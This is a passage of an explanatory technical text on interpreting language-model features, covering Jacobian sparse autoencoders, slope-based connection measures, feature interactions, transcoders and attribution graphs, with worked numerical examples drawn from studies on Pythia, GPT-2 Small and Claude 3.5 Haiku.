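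The first step, τ_k, leaves the activations unchanged, because the input SAE has already set all but k of them to zero, but it affects the derivative. Without τ_k, the slope for an inactive input feature could be nonzero, even though switching that feature on would produce k + 1 active features, which the SAE never does. With τ_k, the slope is exactly zero, so it gives no information about what the feature would do if it were active. If an output feature fires only because some suppressing feature is absent, the Jacobian on that token does not show it.

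### Training for sparse connections

Researchers can compute this Jacobian for any suitable pair of TopK SAEs. In a Jacobian SAE, they also train the pair to make it sparse:

L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ / k²) Σ |J_ij|

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors of the two SAEs, and the third is the average size of the k × k slopes. With λ = 0, the two SAEs train independently as ordinary SAEs. As λ grows, they have to learn features that reconstruct x and y and also have few strong connections between them. The output SAE trains on the layer's output for the real x, not x̂. In an earlier version it trained on the output for x̂, and training was unstable because every change in the first SAE altered the data for the second.

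Training a Jacobian pair takes little extra computation. On Pythia-70M, Farnik and colleagues trained a pair in 72 minutes and a single ordinary SAE in 33 minutes, so the pair took about 9% longer than two ordinary SAEs trained separately.

The penalty greatly reduced the number of sizeable slopes. None became exactly zero, so the researchers counted slopes above small thresholds such as 0.01. Connections still varied widely in strength. In a Jacobian pair for layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the median connection had an average absolute slope of 0.0007, while one of the strongest, between two features that fire just before the "'t" of words like "didn't", reached 0.40.

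With λ around 0.5 for Pythia-410M and 1 for Pythia-70M, the SAEs degraded the model's predictions only slightly more than ordinary SAEs did. Larger values of λ worsened the reconstruction, almost entirely in the output SAE. Feature labels had similar fuzzing scores with and without the penalty, so the sparser connections did not seem to make individual features harder to describe.

The number of slopes above a fixed threshold can fall just because all the slopes shrink, even if the connections are no sparser. For example, if an output feature has slopes of 0.030, 0.015 and 0.012, all three exceed a threshold of 0.01. If every slope halves, only one does, although the relative importance of the inputs is unchanged. Farnik and colleagues checked for this by comparing measures that depend on all the slopes with measures that depend mainly on the largest ones. The measures that depend on all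 the slopes fell, while the others stayed roughly the same, so the penalty had mostly weakened the small slopes.

The same objection applies more strongly to another experiment, in which the researchers repeated the training on models with randomised weights. If the method finds structure that the model learned, connections should be sparser in the trained model than in the randomised ones. They were, with both ordinary and Jacobian SAEs, and the penalty also made a much larger difference in the trained model. A commenter on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, the post that announced the method, replied that training the language model might have made the MLP layer's output smaller, which would also push slopes below the threshold. The commenter suggested scale-independent measures, such as the ratio of two norms, but noted that these still change if the model's activations are stretched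 in one direction. Lucy Farnik agreed with much of this and said that more data on the random models would be useful. The control is therefore encouraging but doesn't settle whether the sparse connections come from learning.

*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, a post about a stricter training method, points out that the penalty also doesn't require an output feature to have the same strong inputs on every token. An output feature with five strong inputs on each token could still have hundreds across a corpus.

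### How well a slope predicts a larger change

A slope describes the effect of a very small change, while researchers usually want to know what would happen if a feature were much weaker or absent. Farnik and colleagues tested this by varying one input feature at a time, with all the others fixed, and recording the activation of one output feature. In a sample of 10,000 such curves between active features:

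- 88% were straight lines.
- 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU, which is zero up to some point and then jumps to a sloping line.
- 2% were neither, though most of these were still fairly close to straight.

The jumps are unsurprising. The output SAE keeps only the k largest activations, so an output feature drops straight to zero when it falls out of the top k.

In a second test on 10 million pairs, the researchers lowered the input feature by 1, a large change given a median activation of 2.5. For 97.7% of the pairs, the output changed by almost exactly the amount the slope predicted. Most of the failures had a slope near zero but a large output change. They typically occurred where the output feature was close to a jump, so lowering the input switched the output feature off.

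These figures are good evidence that the slope is usually reliable in these SAEs, but weaker evidence that it is reliable for the connections that end up in a circuit. Most pairs have slopes near zero, and for many of them it is easy to predict correctly that there is almost no effect. An error rate of 2.3% also means about 24 wrong pairs out of the 1,024 on a token, while a person may be interested in only a few dozen strong ones. The percentages would be more useful if they were also reported separately for the strongest connections.

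A function can be a straight line in each feature separately without being linear as a whole. For example, the product a × b is a straight line in a for any fixed b, but the slope of that line is b. A slope measured on one token can therefore be accurate for that token and wrong for the next, where different features are active.

### Choosing a measure of strength

A small invented example shows why researchers may disagree about which input feature is the strongest, even with perfect knowledge of the computation. Suppose an output feature depends on two input features through a single neuron:

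output = 2·ReLU(0.5a + 0.5b − 0.5)

If a = 2 and b = 0, the neuron's input is 0.5 and the output is 1. The slope in a is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If a = 0.5 and b = 0, the neuron's input is −0.25, so the output and the slope are both 0. But raising a to 2 would switch the output on, so a can affect this output feature even when the slope is zero. Farnik and colleagues' linearity tests would have missed this case because they included only output features that were already active.

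An alternative is to multiply the slope by the input feature's activation. This estimates how much of the current output comes from the feature, rather than the effect of a small increase. In the first case it gives 1 × 2 = 2, which is more than the whole output because the constant −0.5 contributes −1. Setting a to zero would lower the output by only 1, because the output cannot fall below zero.

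Now add a third input feature, c:

output = 2·ReLU(0.5a + 0.5b + 1.5c − 0.5)

On a token with a = 4, b = 0 and c = 0.5, the output is 4.5. Which input matters most depends on the measure:

| | a | c |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 0.5 |
| Slope | 1 | 3 |
| Slope × activation | 4 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.27 | 1.23 |
| Fall in output if set to zero | 4 | 1.5 |

Feature c is three times as important as a when measured by slope, but a is more than twice as important as c by every measure that takes the activation into account. Feature b has the same slope as a but contributes nothing on this token because it is inactive.

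Slope times activation is usually the better measure for explaining why an output feature fired on a particular text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) has a similar rule for a feature's effect on an output score, where a feature is a positive contributor if it is active and its slope is large and positive. The slope alone is better for describing how the layer responds to its inputs in general, because it doesn't favour features that happen to have large activations.

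Either measure still has to be combined across tokens. To find the strongest pairs, Farnik and colleagues averaged the absolute slope over the tokens on which both features were active. This average doesn't account for how often the two features are active together. In their sample of 10,000 documents, the median pair for layer 15 of Pythia-410M was active together on only six tokens, so many of the averages are based on very little data.

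The table's third measure, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a path from a baseline, here zero, to the actual activations, and multiplies the average by the activation. In the example, the neuron is off for the first 18% of the path and on for the rest, so a receives 82% of 4 and c receives 82% of 1.5. These shares add up to 4.5, whereas slope times activation gives 5.5. Integrated gradients requires computing the slope at many points instead of one.

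Arora and colleagues use an alternative that takes less computation for neurons with a smooth activation function called SiLU, φ(z) = z·σ(z), where σ(z) lies between 0 and 1. They treat σ(z) as a constant, which makes the neuron linear in its input. This frozen factor can differ from the true slope even in sign. At z = −2 the slope of SiLU is −0.09, because the curve falls slightly as z increases there, but the frozen factor is 0.12. The slope gives the correct effect of a tiny increase in z, but the frozen factor makes the contributions of all the inputs, including the constant term, add up to the neuron's actual activation. For ReLU, the slope and the frozen factor are the same.

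### Removing the weaker connections

A ranking of connections is most useful if researchers can discard the lowest-ranked ones without changing what the model does. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) turned this into a benchmark. They rank the connections between two SAEs by integrated gradients, combined over many samples, and keep only the n strongest. They then compute each output feature from the input features still connected to it, setting the others to zero. They run the rest of the model on the result and measure how far its predictions differ from the original model's. Repeating this for many values of n gives a curve, and the area under it is the score. A low score means that a few connections are enough to keep the predictions close to the original model's.

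This is a more direct test than counting small slopes, because a connection with a small slope may still matter and many weak connections may matter together. The benefit of Jacobian SAEs turned out to be modest. In a four-layer model with only 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare, their total score across the MLP layers was 8.5% better than that of ordinary TopK SAEs. The result varied by layer:

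| Layer | Improvement of Jacobian over TopK SAEs |
|---|---|
| 0 | −602% |
| 1 | 24.5% |
| 2 | 9.6% |
| 3 | −14.1% |

The dramatic figure for layer 0 is weak evidence because both scores there were tiny compared with those of the other layers, and the researchers suspect a badly chosen λ. The layer 3 result is harder to dismiss. The score also depends on reconstruction quality, so a pair with sparser connections can score worse because its features reproduce the layer less accurately. This is a reasonable way to score a circuit, since sparse connections are of little use if the model's behaviour depends on what the features omit.

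Fillingham and colleagues also propose Staircase SAEs, which reduce connections by reusing features. An MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, so many features are present both before and after the layer. Two SAEs trained separately may represent the same feature differently, which creates connections that reflect the SAEs more than the model. In a Staircase SAE, each later dictionary contains all the features of the earlier ones plus new ones.

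Across the MLP layer and the residual stream together, Staircase SAEs improved the total score by 19%, though only the first layer improved and the other three got worse. The researchers also report a 60% improvement in a relative score, which divides the area by the number of possible connections. This division favours Staircase SAEs because they have more possible connections. The researchers note that adding features that are never active would also improve this score. The 19% figure is therefore more informative for someone reading the connections. In GPT-2 Small, the relative score improved by 39%, but this check didn't include Jacobian SAEs.

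### Features that meet inside one neuron

All these measures score one input feature at a time, which can mislead when several features act through the same neuron. In the earlier formula with two inputs, if a = b = 0.8, either feature alone leaves the neuron off, because 0.4 − 0.5 is negative, but together they give an output of 0.6. Setting either one to zero removes the whole 0.6, so the two effects add up to twice the output. A list of separate connections would show two equally strong inputs, but not that the output feature needs both.

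*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) introduces a measure for such meetings. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single set of features. At each neuron k, active feature j adds some amount c_jk to the neuron's input. The feature with the largest absolute amount is the dominant one. The interaction between the dominant feature i and another feature j is

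I_k(i, j) = ‖w_k‖ · |c_jk| / N

where w_k is the vector of the neuron's output weights and N is a normalising constant for the layer. The formula comes from asking how wrong an account of the layer would be if it used only the dominant feature at each neuron. The error is small if the other features contribute little, or if the neuron itself has little effect on the output.

With ordinary crosscoders for a 33-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, the dominant feature supplied on average 30% of a neuron's total absolute input from features. Most neurons therefore respond to a mixture of features, even on a single token. Penalizing the non-dominant contributions during training raised the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with an increase in error of about 20%.

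The researchers then deleted everything except the dominant feature at each neuron. In the middle of the model, a crosscoder with a moderate penalty kept 63% of the performance of its full reconstruction, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. But the stronger penalty that gave a share of 80% halved the quality of the full reconstruction in that layer. The model's predictions therefore got considerably worse even though the average error rose only slightly.

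The measure is also broader than its name suggests. Suppose two features add 2 and 1 to the input of a ReLU neuron that has no constant. The neuron's activation is 3, exactly the sum of what each feature would produce alone, so neither feature changes the effect of the other. The measure still records an interaction, because ignoring the second feature would cause an error. A stricter test compares the neuron's activation with both features, with each one alone and with neither:

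φ(both) − φ(i alone) − φ(j alone) + φ(neither)

This is 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0 here, but 0.6 in the example with a = b = 0.8, after multiplying the neuron's activation by 2 to get the output. Shapley–Taylor interaction indices average differences of this kind over possible combinations of the other features. The computation they require grows exponentially with the number of features, while the computation for the simpler measure grows linearly. *Interactions between crosscoder features* compares the two in deletion experiments and finds similar patterns, so the simpler measure seems useful for finding neurons to examine more closely.

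*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a related idea to components of a model's weights instead of its activations. It counts how often two components both contribute strongly to the same MLP neuron on the same token. The researchers call the result crude, partly because it does not show whether these shared contributions affect the model's output. The crosscoder measure accounts for the size of a neuron's output weights, but not for whether later layers use that output.

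### Larger models and gated layers

Most of this evidence comes from small models. The largest model Farnik and colleagues study has 410 million parameters. They also analyze one MLP layer at a time, so their method finds connections between features across a single layer rather than a path through the model.

Extending the Jacobian beyond the MLP layer takes more work. Transformers usually normalise the residual stream before each layer, which makes every entry of the layer's input depend on all the others. Fillingham and colleagues replaced this normalisation with a function that acts on each entry separately, then trained the model further to adapt to it. They still could not train Jacobian SAEs effectively across a whole transformer block. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) computes a Jacobian through a block of Pythia-70M at one token position, while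 holding fixed the information that attention reads from earlier positions. It checks the derivatives by moving activations a millionth up and down and measuring the change. This confirms that the derivatives are correct, but not that they predict larger changes.

For the gated MLP layers of most recent models, the formula above needs a second term. If a neuron's activation is h = φ(g)·u, where g and u are weighted sums of the layer's input, its slope with respect to input feature j is

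∂h/∂s_j = φ′(g)·u·(∂g/∂s_j) + φ(g)·(∂u/∂s_j)

This is not much harder to compute, and Farnik and colleagues expect the extension to be fairly easy. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) already uses Jacobians of the MLP layers in Gemma 3 4B to judge how closely transcoders match them. It is less clear whether the connections would be as close to linear. When the gate is well above zero, φ(g) is close to g, so h is close to g·u. An input feature that affects both g and u then has a curved effect on the neuron, even if nothing switches on or off. The effects of many neurons might still average out to be nearly linear, but the 88% and 97.7% figures come from Pythia models, which have no gates.

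## Interpreting a connection from the examples of both features

To interpret a connected pair, a researcher puts the passages for the input feature next to those for the output feature and looks for a reason why the first would affect the second. A single feature has one activation per token, so there is only one way to rank its passages. A pair has three numbers per token, and each ranking selects different text:

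- Ranking by the input feature's activation shows what the input feature responds to, whether or not the output feature fires there.
- Ranking by the output feature's activation shows what the output feature responds to, whether or not the input feature had anything to do with it.
- Ranking by the Jacobian element, the slope of the output feature with respect to the input feature, shows where a small change in the input feature would have the largest effect. Because this slope is zero unless both features are active, every passage has a token on which both fire.

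Suppose a pet feature equals 0.3 times a cat feature plus 0.6 times a dog feature, and a researcher is studying the connection from the cat feature to the pet feature. Ranking passages by the cat feature's activation gives passages about cats, while ranking them by the pet feature's activation gives mostly passages about dogs. Ranking them by the slope of the pet feature with respect to the cat feature hardly separates them, because the slope is 0.3 whether a passage mentions cats faintly or strongly.

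In a sample of 10,000 tokens from Pythia-70M, most of the correlations between the three quantities were only about 0.1, although Farnik and colleagues had expected the quantities to rise and fall together. This figure is rough because the sample is small for features that fire rarely. But we would expect a weak correlation between slope and activation in a nearly linear layer, as in the pet example.

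They therefore recorded all three quantities, in the following steps:

1. They ran the model on the first 10,000 documents from the English part of C4, a large collection of web pages, and computed the average absolute slope of each pair.
2. They took the 32 pairs with the highest averages.
3. For each pair, they collected passages of 16 tokens and kept those with the largest slopes.
4. They printed each passage three times, shading the tokens by slope, by input activation and by output activation.

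The triple display lets a reader see whether the two features fire on the same word. But the passages are half as long as those Paulo and colleagues used for single features, so they show even less context.

### Five published pairs

The researchers published 12 passages for each of five pairs, all from layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They chose these from the top 32 to illustrate the patterns they had seen.

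- **Negative contractions.** Both features fire on the token just before "'t", such as "didn" or "couldn".
- **"There".** The input feature fires weakly on "there" and strongly on a modal verb that follows it, as in "there may be". The output feature fires on both words.
- **German names.** Both features fire weakly on parts of names such as "Greifswald" and "Schwandt".
- **"Non-".** Both features fire strongly on the two tokens of "non-", with or without a capital.
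- **Food service.** Both features fire in contexts such as catering, brewing and restaurants.

In four of the five pairs, a reader would give both features the same label. The examples show that a concept present before the layer is also present in its output, but they give little evidence about what the layer computed.

The output SAE is trained only on what the MLP layer adds to the residual stream, so the layer must have added something at "didn". It may have strengthened the existing signal, made "'t" more likely as the next token, or partly erased a signal that was no longer needed. All three would produce the same two lists of passages. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to compare the directions of the two features and the tokens they promote.

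Features with the same top examples can have quite different effects. *From Input to Output* (2026) compares what activates a feature with what the feature promotes, for 215 features with well-supported descriptions of both. For most of them, the two descriptions were not equivalent. For example, one feature fires on text about progress and promotes British English conventions, with no established link between the two.

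Conversely, different labels do not show that a layer has computed anything. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) follows a feature through the first six layers of GPT-2 Small. Between each layer and the next, the feature's activations had a correlation of at least 0.96. Yet its automatic labels included "instances of the word 'panic'" in one layer and words for urgency or crisis in another. Someone who read only the labels might think the model had derived urgency from panic.

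Ranking pairs by slope probably also favours uninformative pairs. A feature that mostly copies one input can have a single large slope, whereas a feature that combines ten inputs may have ten moderate slopes. The feature that combines inputs would be more interesting to interpret, but its connections would rank lower.

### How much the input feature contributes

The published tables also contain numbers that help to interpret the pairs. For each passage they give the largest slope, the largest input activation and the largest output activation. If the connection is roughly linear, the product of the first two is an upper limit on what the input feature contributes at any token in the passage. Dividing this product by the largest output activation gives the following medians:

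| Pair | Largest slope | Slope × input, as a share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Negative contractions | 0.40 | 116% |
| "There" | 0.33 | 5% |
| German names | 0.28 | 55% |
| "Non-" | 0.25 | 105% |
| Food service | 0.23 | 22% |

Shares can exceed 100% because constants and other features may lower the output. For "non-" and the contractions, the input feature could account for the output feature's whole activation, which fits the idea that the two features in each pair are close to copies.

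The "there" pair has the second-largest slope but is very different. In nine of its 12 passages, the input activation stays below 1 while the output activation reaches about 4.6, so the input feature supplies at most 7% of the output activation. Something else makes the output feature fire on "there", and the examples for this pair don't show what. Plausibly, the output feature responds to "there" constructions in general, and the input feature is one of several contributors and matters mainly when a modal verb follows.

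The passages are also less varied than one might expect from their number. In the list for German names, three of the 12 are nearly identical advertisements for Cadbury eggs, two mention Bergen County, and one is in Indonesian. The two features may respond to word pieces that are common in German names, such as "Berg" and "en", rather than to the names themselves. The list for food service includes a theatre's repertory and an order for products in unusual colours.

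Farnik and colleagues found the pairs generally interpretable, but they called interpreting them properly a "very subtle and complex" problem and left it to future work. A reader of their post commented that a compelling qualitative example would make the paper more convincing, and Lucy Farnik agreed. She also wrote that the sparse graphs may miss important causal connections, because the penalty on slopes doesn't perfectly match what researchers care about.

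A later attempt had similar results. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* presents the first three active features from each of four dictionaries for Pythia-70M, with some of their strongest inputs, which is a fairer sample than five chosen pairs. The connections were often but not always interpretable, and one of the 12 features had no discernible pattern. The author doubted that the connections gave much more insight than the largest weights between ordinary SAEs. The median feature had about 100 connections, so a few strong ones were only a small part of its input.

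### Whether the ranking favours rare pairs

Most pairs, as mentioned earlier, are seldom active together. Averages over so few tokens vary widely, so rare pairs could reach the top of the ranking by chance. The median pair has even fewer joint activations in the smaller models:

| Model and layer | Tokens with both active, median pair | Tokens with both active, mean | Average slope, median pair |
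|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 3 | 179 | −0.0014 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 2 | 63 | −0.0008 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 15 | 6 | 119 | −0.0002 |

The means are far higher than the medians because a few pairs are active together extremely often.

However, chance alone probably doesn't explain which pairs ranked highest. In Pythia-410M, the absolute slope of a given pair has a standard deviation of about 0.0007 across tokens, on average. With six tokens, chance would typically shift the pair's average by about 0.0007/√6 ≈ 0.0003. The slopes of the five published pairs are hundreds of times larger. This estimate is least reliable for the rarest pairs, because two tokens are too few to measure well how much a slope varies, and both may come from the same document.

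Because the average doesn't account for frequency, a pair with a slope of 0.3 on five tokens ranks above one with a slope of 0.1 on 5,000 tokens. This ranking is reasonable for explaining a particular prompt on which the rare pair is active. The sum of the absolute contributions over all tokens would be a better guide for a general description of the layer.

Requiring a minimum number of joint activations would remove the least reliable averages. Balcells and colleagues warn that correlations based on fewer than about ten joint activations may be spurious. But such a minimum would exclude most pairs. Between two neighbouring layers of GPT-2 Small, 86% of feature pairs had ten or fewer joint activations in 10 million tokens.

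### "Former", "old" or "young"

The sparse regression on Pythia-70M described in the previous section produced more informative examples. For one output feature in layer 1, it found

output = 0.26·former + 0.23·old + 0.10·young

where each word stands for an input feature that fires on it. The output feature fires on all three words, and about half as strongly on "young" as on the other two, which is roughly what the coefficients predict. The researchers describe this as a weighted OR. A sum can work as an OR here because the three words cannot occupy the same token position, so usually only one term is large.

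This is a better explanation than a pair of matching labels because the formula shows how the layer could build the output feature from narrower inputs. The coefficients also predict the relative strength of the output, and the passages roughly match that prediction.

A reader who looked only at the output feature's top examples would probably have missed part of this. In one passage the "former" feature activates at 9.4 and contributes 0.26 × 9.4 = 2.4 to the output. The same activation of the "young" feature would contribute only 0.9. The output feature's top examples would therefore tend to contain "former" and "old", and a reader who compared them with the examples for "young" might conclude that the connection made no sense.

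Weights alone do not always distinguish an OR from an AND. The researchers give the example of a feature computed as

ReLU(2.1a + 1.5b − 4)

If a is 3, it can activate the feature by itself, because 6.3 − 4 is positive. If a and b are both 1.5, neither is enough alone, but together they give 3.15 + 2.25 − 4 = 1.4. The same weights act as an OR for strong activations and as an AND for weaker ones. A reader has to see how strongly the inputs usually activate to know which description fits.

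### Why negative connections are hard to see

The regression also found an output feature in layer 1 with a negative connection:

output = 0.68·said − 0.21·said after a quotation

The first input feature fires on "said" and similar verbs. The second fires on these verbs when they come shortly after a quotation. In one passage, removing the quotation mark reduced this second feature's activation on "says" from 5.1 to 0. The output feature fires on "said" when there is no earlier quotation, so the researchers read the formula as "said" AND NOT "after a quotation".

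A reader can't see the subtraction in the output feature's top examples, because the second input feature is inactive in those passages and subtracts nothing. The reader would see verbs of speech without quotations and might not notice that quotations are missing. Even a reader who noticed couldn't tell from the passages whether the second input feature suppresses the output feature or the first input feature never fires after quotations.

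The other two rankings have related problems. The output feature is weak or inactive in the suppressing feature's top examples, so the two lists may seem to concern different kinds of text. The Jacobian element is zero when the output feature is off, so a ranking by slope includes only tokens where suppression was incomplete, and it would never show a connection in which one feature always suppressed the other completely.

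Negative connections are common. More than half of the pairs in each of the three models had a negative average slope, as the medians in the last column of the table above show. However, the published passages come with only the absolute value of the slope. For the contractions, the slope is almost certainly positive, because passages with higher input activations also tend to have higher output activations. For the other pairs, it is best to get the sign directly from the Jacobian.

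The coefficients alone are not enough to support the AND NOT reading. With an activation of 5.1, the quotation feature subtracts 0.21 × 5.1 = 1.07, which cancels the first feature's contribution only if that feature's activation is below about 1.6. The quotation feature must be more than three times as active as the first one to switch the output off. If the two were equally active, the output would keep about 70% of its strength. A reader therefore needs both features' activations on the same quoted passages. Almost none of the first feature's top examples contain quotations, so it may exclude some quoted passages without the quotation feature.

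The pattern could also come from the SAEs. In feature absorption, a general feature doesn't fire on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature fires instead. An output SAE might have one feature for "said" after quotations and another for the remaining cases, because SAEs are trained to use few features per token. The regression would then need a negative coefficient to reproduce the gap in the second feature. Farnik and colleagues consider absorption unlikely to be a property of the model's actual computation.

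### Finding passages in which one feature suppresses another

Passages that push the output feature furthest below zero may not show clearly what suppresses it. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) explains why the equivalent method works poorly in image models. ReLU turns both −1 and −50 into zero, so the difference has no effect on later layers. In an experiment, participants could learn to predict the most strongly inhibiting images from the most strongly activating ones for the first layer of a network, but not for later layers.

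They suggest looking instead for images that both strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature. For each image, they multiply the activation of every earlier unit by its slope, then add up the positive and negative products separately. The useful images have large sums of both kinds and a total just below zero, so the feature would have fired on them without the inhibition.

Suppose the "said" feature has an activation of 4 and the quotation feature has an activation of 14. The "said" feature adds 0.68 × 4 = 2.72 to the output feature's input and the quotation feature subtracts 0.21 × 14 = 2.94, so the output feature stays off. It also stays off in a passage about the weather, where both contributions are zero, but only the first passage is evidence that the quotation feature suppresses the output feature.

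Even such passages can be misleading when features are in superposition. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six independent inputs. With 12 hidden neurons, each output depended only on its own input. With fewer neurons, unrelated inputs both excited and inhibited an output, and the negative weights mostly cancelled the interference. In the deeper layers of a large image network, the same images tended to have strong mixed effects on many different features, as interference would also produce. Some of the small negative slopes in language models may have a similar origin, in which case a reader might find no reason for them in the text.

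An input feature can also suppress an output feature without a negative weight. In a TopK SAE, it can push one output feature out of the top k by strengthening another, and the slope between the input feature and the suppressed feature does not reveal this.

### What a reading of a pair should establish

A reader first needs to know whether the connection is positive or negative, because related labels are consistent with both. A feature for quotations could plausibly strengthen or weaken a feature for "said", and it is easy to invent an explanation for either after the fact.

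The next thing to check is how often the input feature fires without the output feature, and how often the output feature fires without the input feature. Balcells and colleagues define two measures for this:

sufficiency = tokens with both active / tokens with the input feature active

necessity = tokens with both active / tokens with the output feature active

Suppose the "old" feature fires on 1,000 tokens, and the output feature fires on 950 of them and on 3,000 tokens in total. The sufficiency is 0.95 and the necessity is 950/3,000 = 0.32. The "old" feature is usually enough to make the output feature fire, but most of the output feature's activity has other sources. To explain the output feature, the reader has to find those sources, which would include "former" and "young".

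Now suppose the "said" feature fires on 1,000 tokens, and the output feature fires on 600 of them and on only 10 others. The sufficiency is 0.60 and the necessity is 600/610 = 0.98. The output feature rarely fires without the "said" feature, but something else determines whether it fires when "said" is active. The most informative passages are the 400 in which "said" was active and the output feature was not. If quotations are common in those 400 and rare in the 600, that supports the AND NOT reading. None of the three rankings by highest value is designed to find these passages.

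Balcells and colleagues used the measures to search GPT-2 Small for logical combinations. One feature for mentions of Estonia fired almost only when two earlier features were active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia (necessity of at least 0.999 for both). This resembles an AND, but high necessity does not show that the output feature fires whenever both inputs do. One of the inputs already seems to respond to Estonia, so the later feature may be mostly a continuation of it. In an OR-like example, either of two features for "Life" in different names was sufficient to activate a more general "Life" feature, though other inputs might activate it too.

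The results depend on the threshold for counting a feature as active. Balcells and colleagues used 20% of the feature's maximum activation. The input feature of the "there" pair reaches 7.6 in some text, so by their threshold it would count as inactive in most of its published passages, where its activation is below 1.

These measures also describe only which features fire together. When Balcells and colleagues set earlier features to zero, the effect on later features was only weakly related to the correlation between the earlier and later features. The passages can suggest what a connection does, but a reader also needs a slope or an intervention to show that the input feature is responsible for the effect.

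## Connecting features of different layers into a circuit

The Jacobian describes connections across one MLP layer, but most behaviours involve many layers. A feature in layer 3 can influence one in layer 10 through the residual stream, attention heads, and every MLP layer in between. The slopes of those MLP layers change from token to token, so a product of several slopes is accurate only for the text on which researchers measured it. One solution is to replace each MLP layer with a substitute whose connections have fixed weights. Another is to keep the original layers and estimate how much each feature affects the model's output on particular texts.

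### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the input of an MLP layer and z is the list of feature activations. As in an SAE, each feature has an encoder vector (its row of W_enc) and a decoder vector (its column of W_dec). Only the training target differs: a transcoder has to reproduce the MLP layer's output instead of its own input. Dunefsky and colleagues minimise

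L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A transcoder is therefore an MLP layer itself, much wider than the original but with only a few neurons active at a time.

To motivate transcoders, Dunefsky and colleagues imagine an experiment on one text which shows that a Polish-surname feature before an MLP layer makes a feature after the layer fire. The experiment doesn't show whether an English-surname feature would have the same effect on other texts, or whether the Polish-surname feature sometimes fires without the later one. With SAEs on both sides of the layer, gradients between features can't answer these questions because they change from text to text. In a transcoder, each feature has its own ReLU, and only additions and fixed multiplications lie between one feature's activation and the next feature's input. This doesn't establish that the transcoder computes its output in the same way as the original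 layer.

### Attribution between two transcoder features

When a transcoder feature fires, it adds its decoder vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. A later feature computes its input by taking the dot product of its encoder vector with the stream, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Since the stream is a sum, each earlier feature has its own share of that dot product. The share of feature i in the input of a later feature j, at the same token, is

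attribution = z_i × (d_i · e_j)

where z_i is the activation of feature i, d_i is its decoder vector and e_j is the encoder vector of feature j. As written, the formula leaves out the normalisation before each layer, which rescales the stream by an amount that depends on the text.

For an invented example, take a stream with only three entries and a later feature with the encoder vector (0.5, 3, 0.2). Three earlier features could influence it:

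| Earlier feature | Decoder vector | Weight (d · e) | Activation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 2) | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| B | (0, 2, 0) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−1, 0, 1) | −0.3 | 2 | −0.6 |

If constants and everything else together contribute −1, the later feature's input is 3.6 + 0 − 0.6 − 1 = 2, so its activation is 2. Without A, the input would be −1.6 and the feature would be off.

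The weights in the third column are the same for every text, so a researcher can calculate them once from the transcoders, without running the model. The activations in the fourth column depend on the text. On a passage where A has an activation of 1, it contributes 0.9 instead of 3.6, but the weight is still 0.9. For SAE features on either side of an MLP layer, slope times activation doesn't separate this way because the slope also changes with the text.

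Attention heads require an extra term, because they bring in information from other positions. A head at position t reads the stream at an earlier position s, transforms it with a fixed matrix W_OV, and adds the result at t, weighted by how much attention it pays to s. The share of position s in the input of feature j is

attention weight × ((W_OVᵀ e_j) · x_s)

The vector W_OVᵀ e_j acts like a second encoder vector for feature j, applied to the stream at position s. It shows what the stream there would have to contain for the head's output to activate feature j. If the head's attention weight on s is 0.5 and the dot product of this vector with the stream is 3, position s contributes 1.5 to feature j's pre-activation.

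To build a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature on one text and find the earlier features and heads with the largest attributions. They repeat the search for each of those, keeping only the top contributors at every step, and then merge the resulting paths into a graph.

### When a large weight means little

In the table, feature B has by far the largest weight but contributes nothing. It may contribute on other texts, in which case the weight helps explain how the model behaves in general. But B may also never fire in any context where the later feature could be relevant, and then the connection has no effect on the model's behavior.

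Connections between unrelated features are common. A transcoder has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be orthogonal. If two vectors of length 1 point in random directions in a stream with 1,000 dimensions, their dot product is typically about 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03 in magnitude. Among a million random pairs, the largest would be about 0.15.

Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. In an 18-layer model, they took a feature that promotes the names of games and listed the features with the largest weights to it. Many were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. The researchers then multiplied each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target fires:

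adjusted weight = (d_i · e_j) × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

Here a_i and a_j are the two activations and E is the average over many tokens. If A has activations of 4, 1, 3 and 0 on four tokens, and the later feature has 2, 1, 0 and 0, the ratio is (8 + 1)/3 = 3, so A's weight of 0.9 becomes 2.7. If B fires only on the last two tokens, where the later feature is inactive, its weight of 6 becomes 0.

After this adjustment, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense. Another game-name feature and one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated features dropped out. But the ranking now depended heavily on which features fire together, and some connections with tiny weights ranked high only because their features often did. Like the ranking by slope, the adjustment also misses cases where one feature completely suppresses another, because two features that are never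 active together have an adjusted weight of zero.

Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they limited the text instead. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the weights between these features were interpretable. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feeds features for results ending in 5. Arithmetic is an unusually favourable case because researchers can list every possible input and see exactly when each feature fires.

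### De-embeddings

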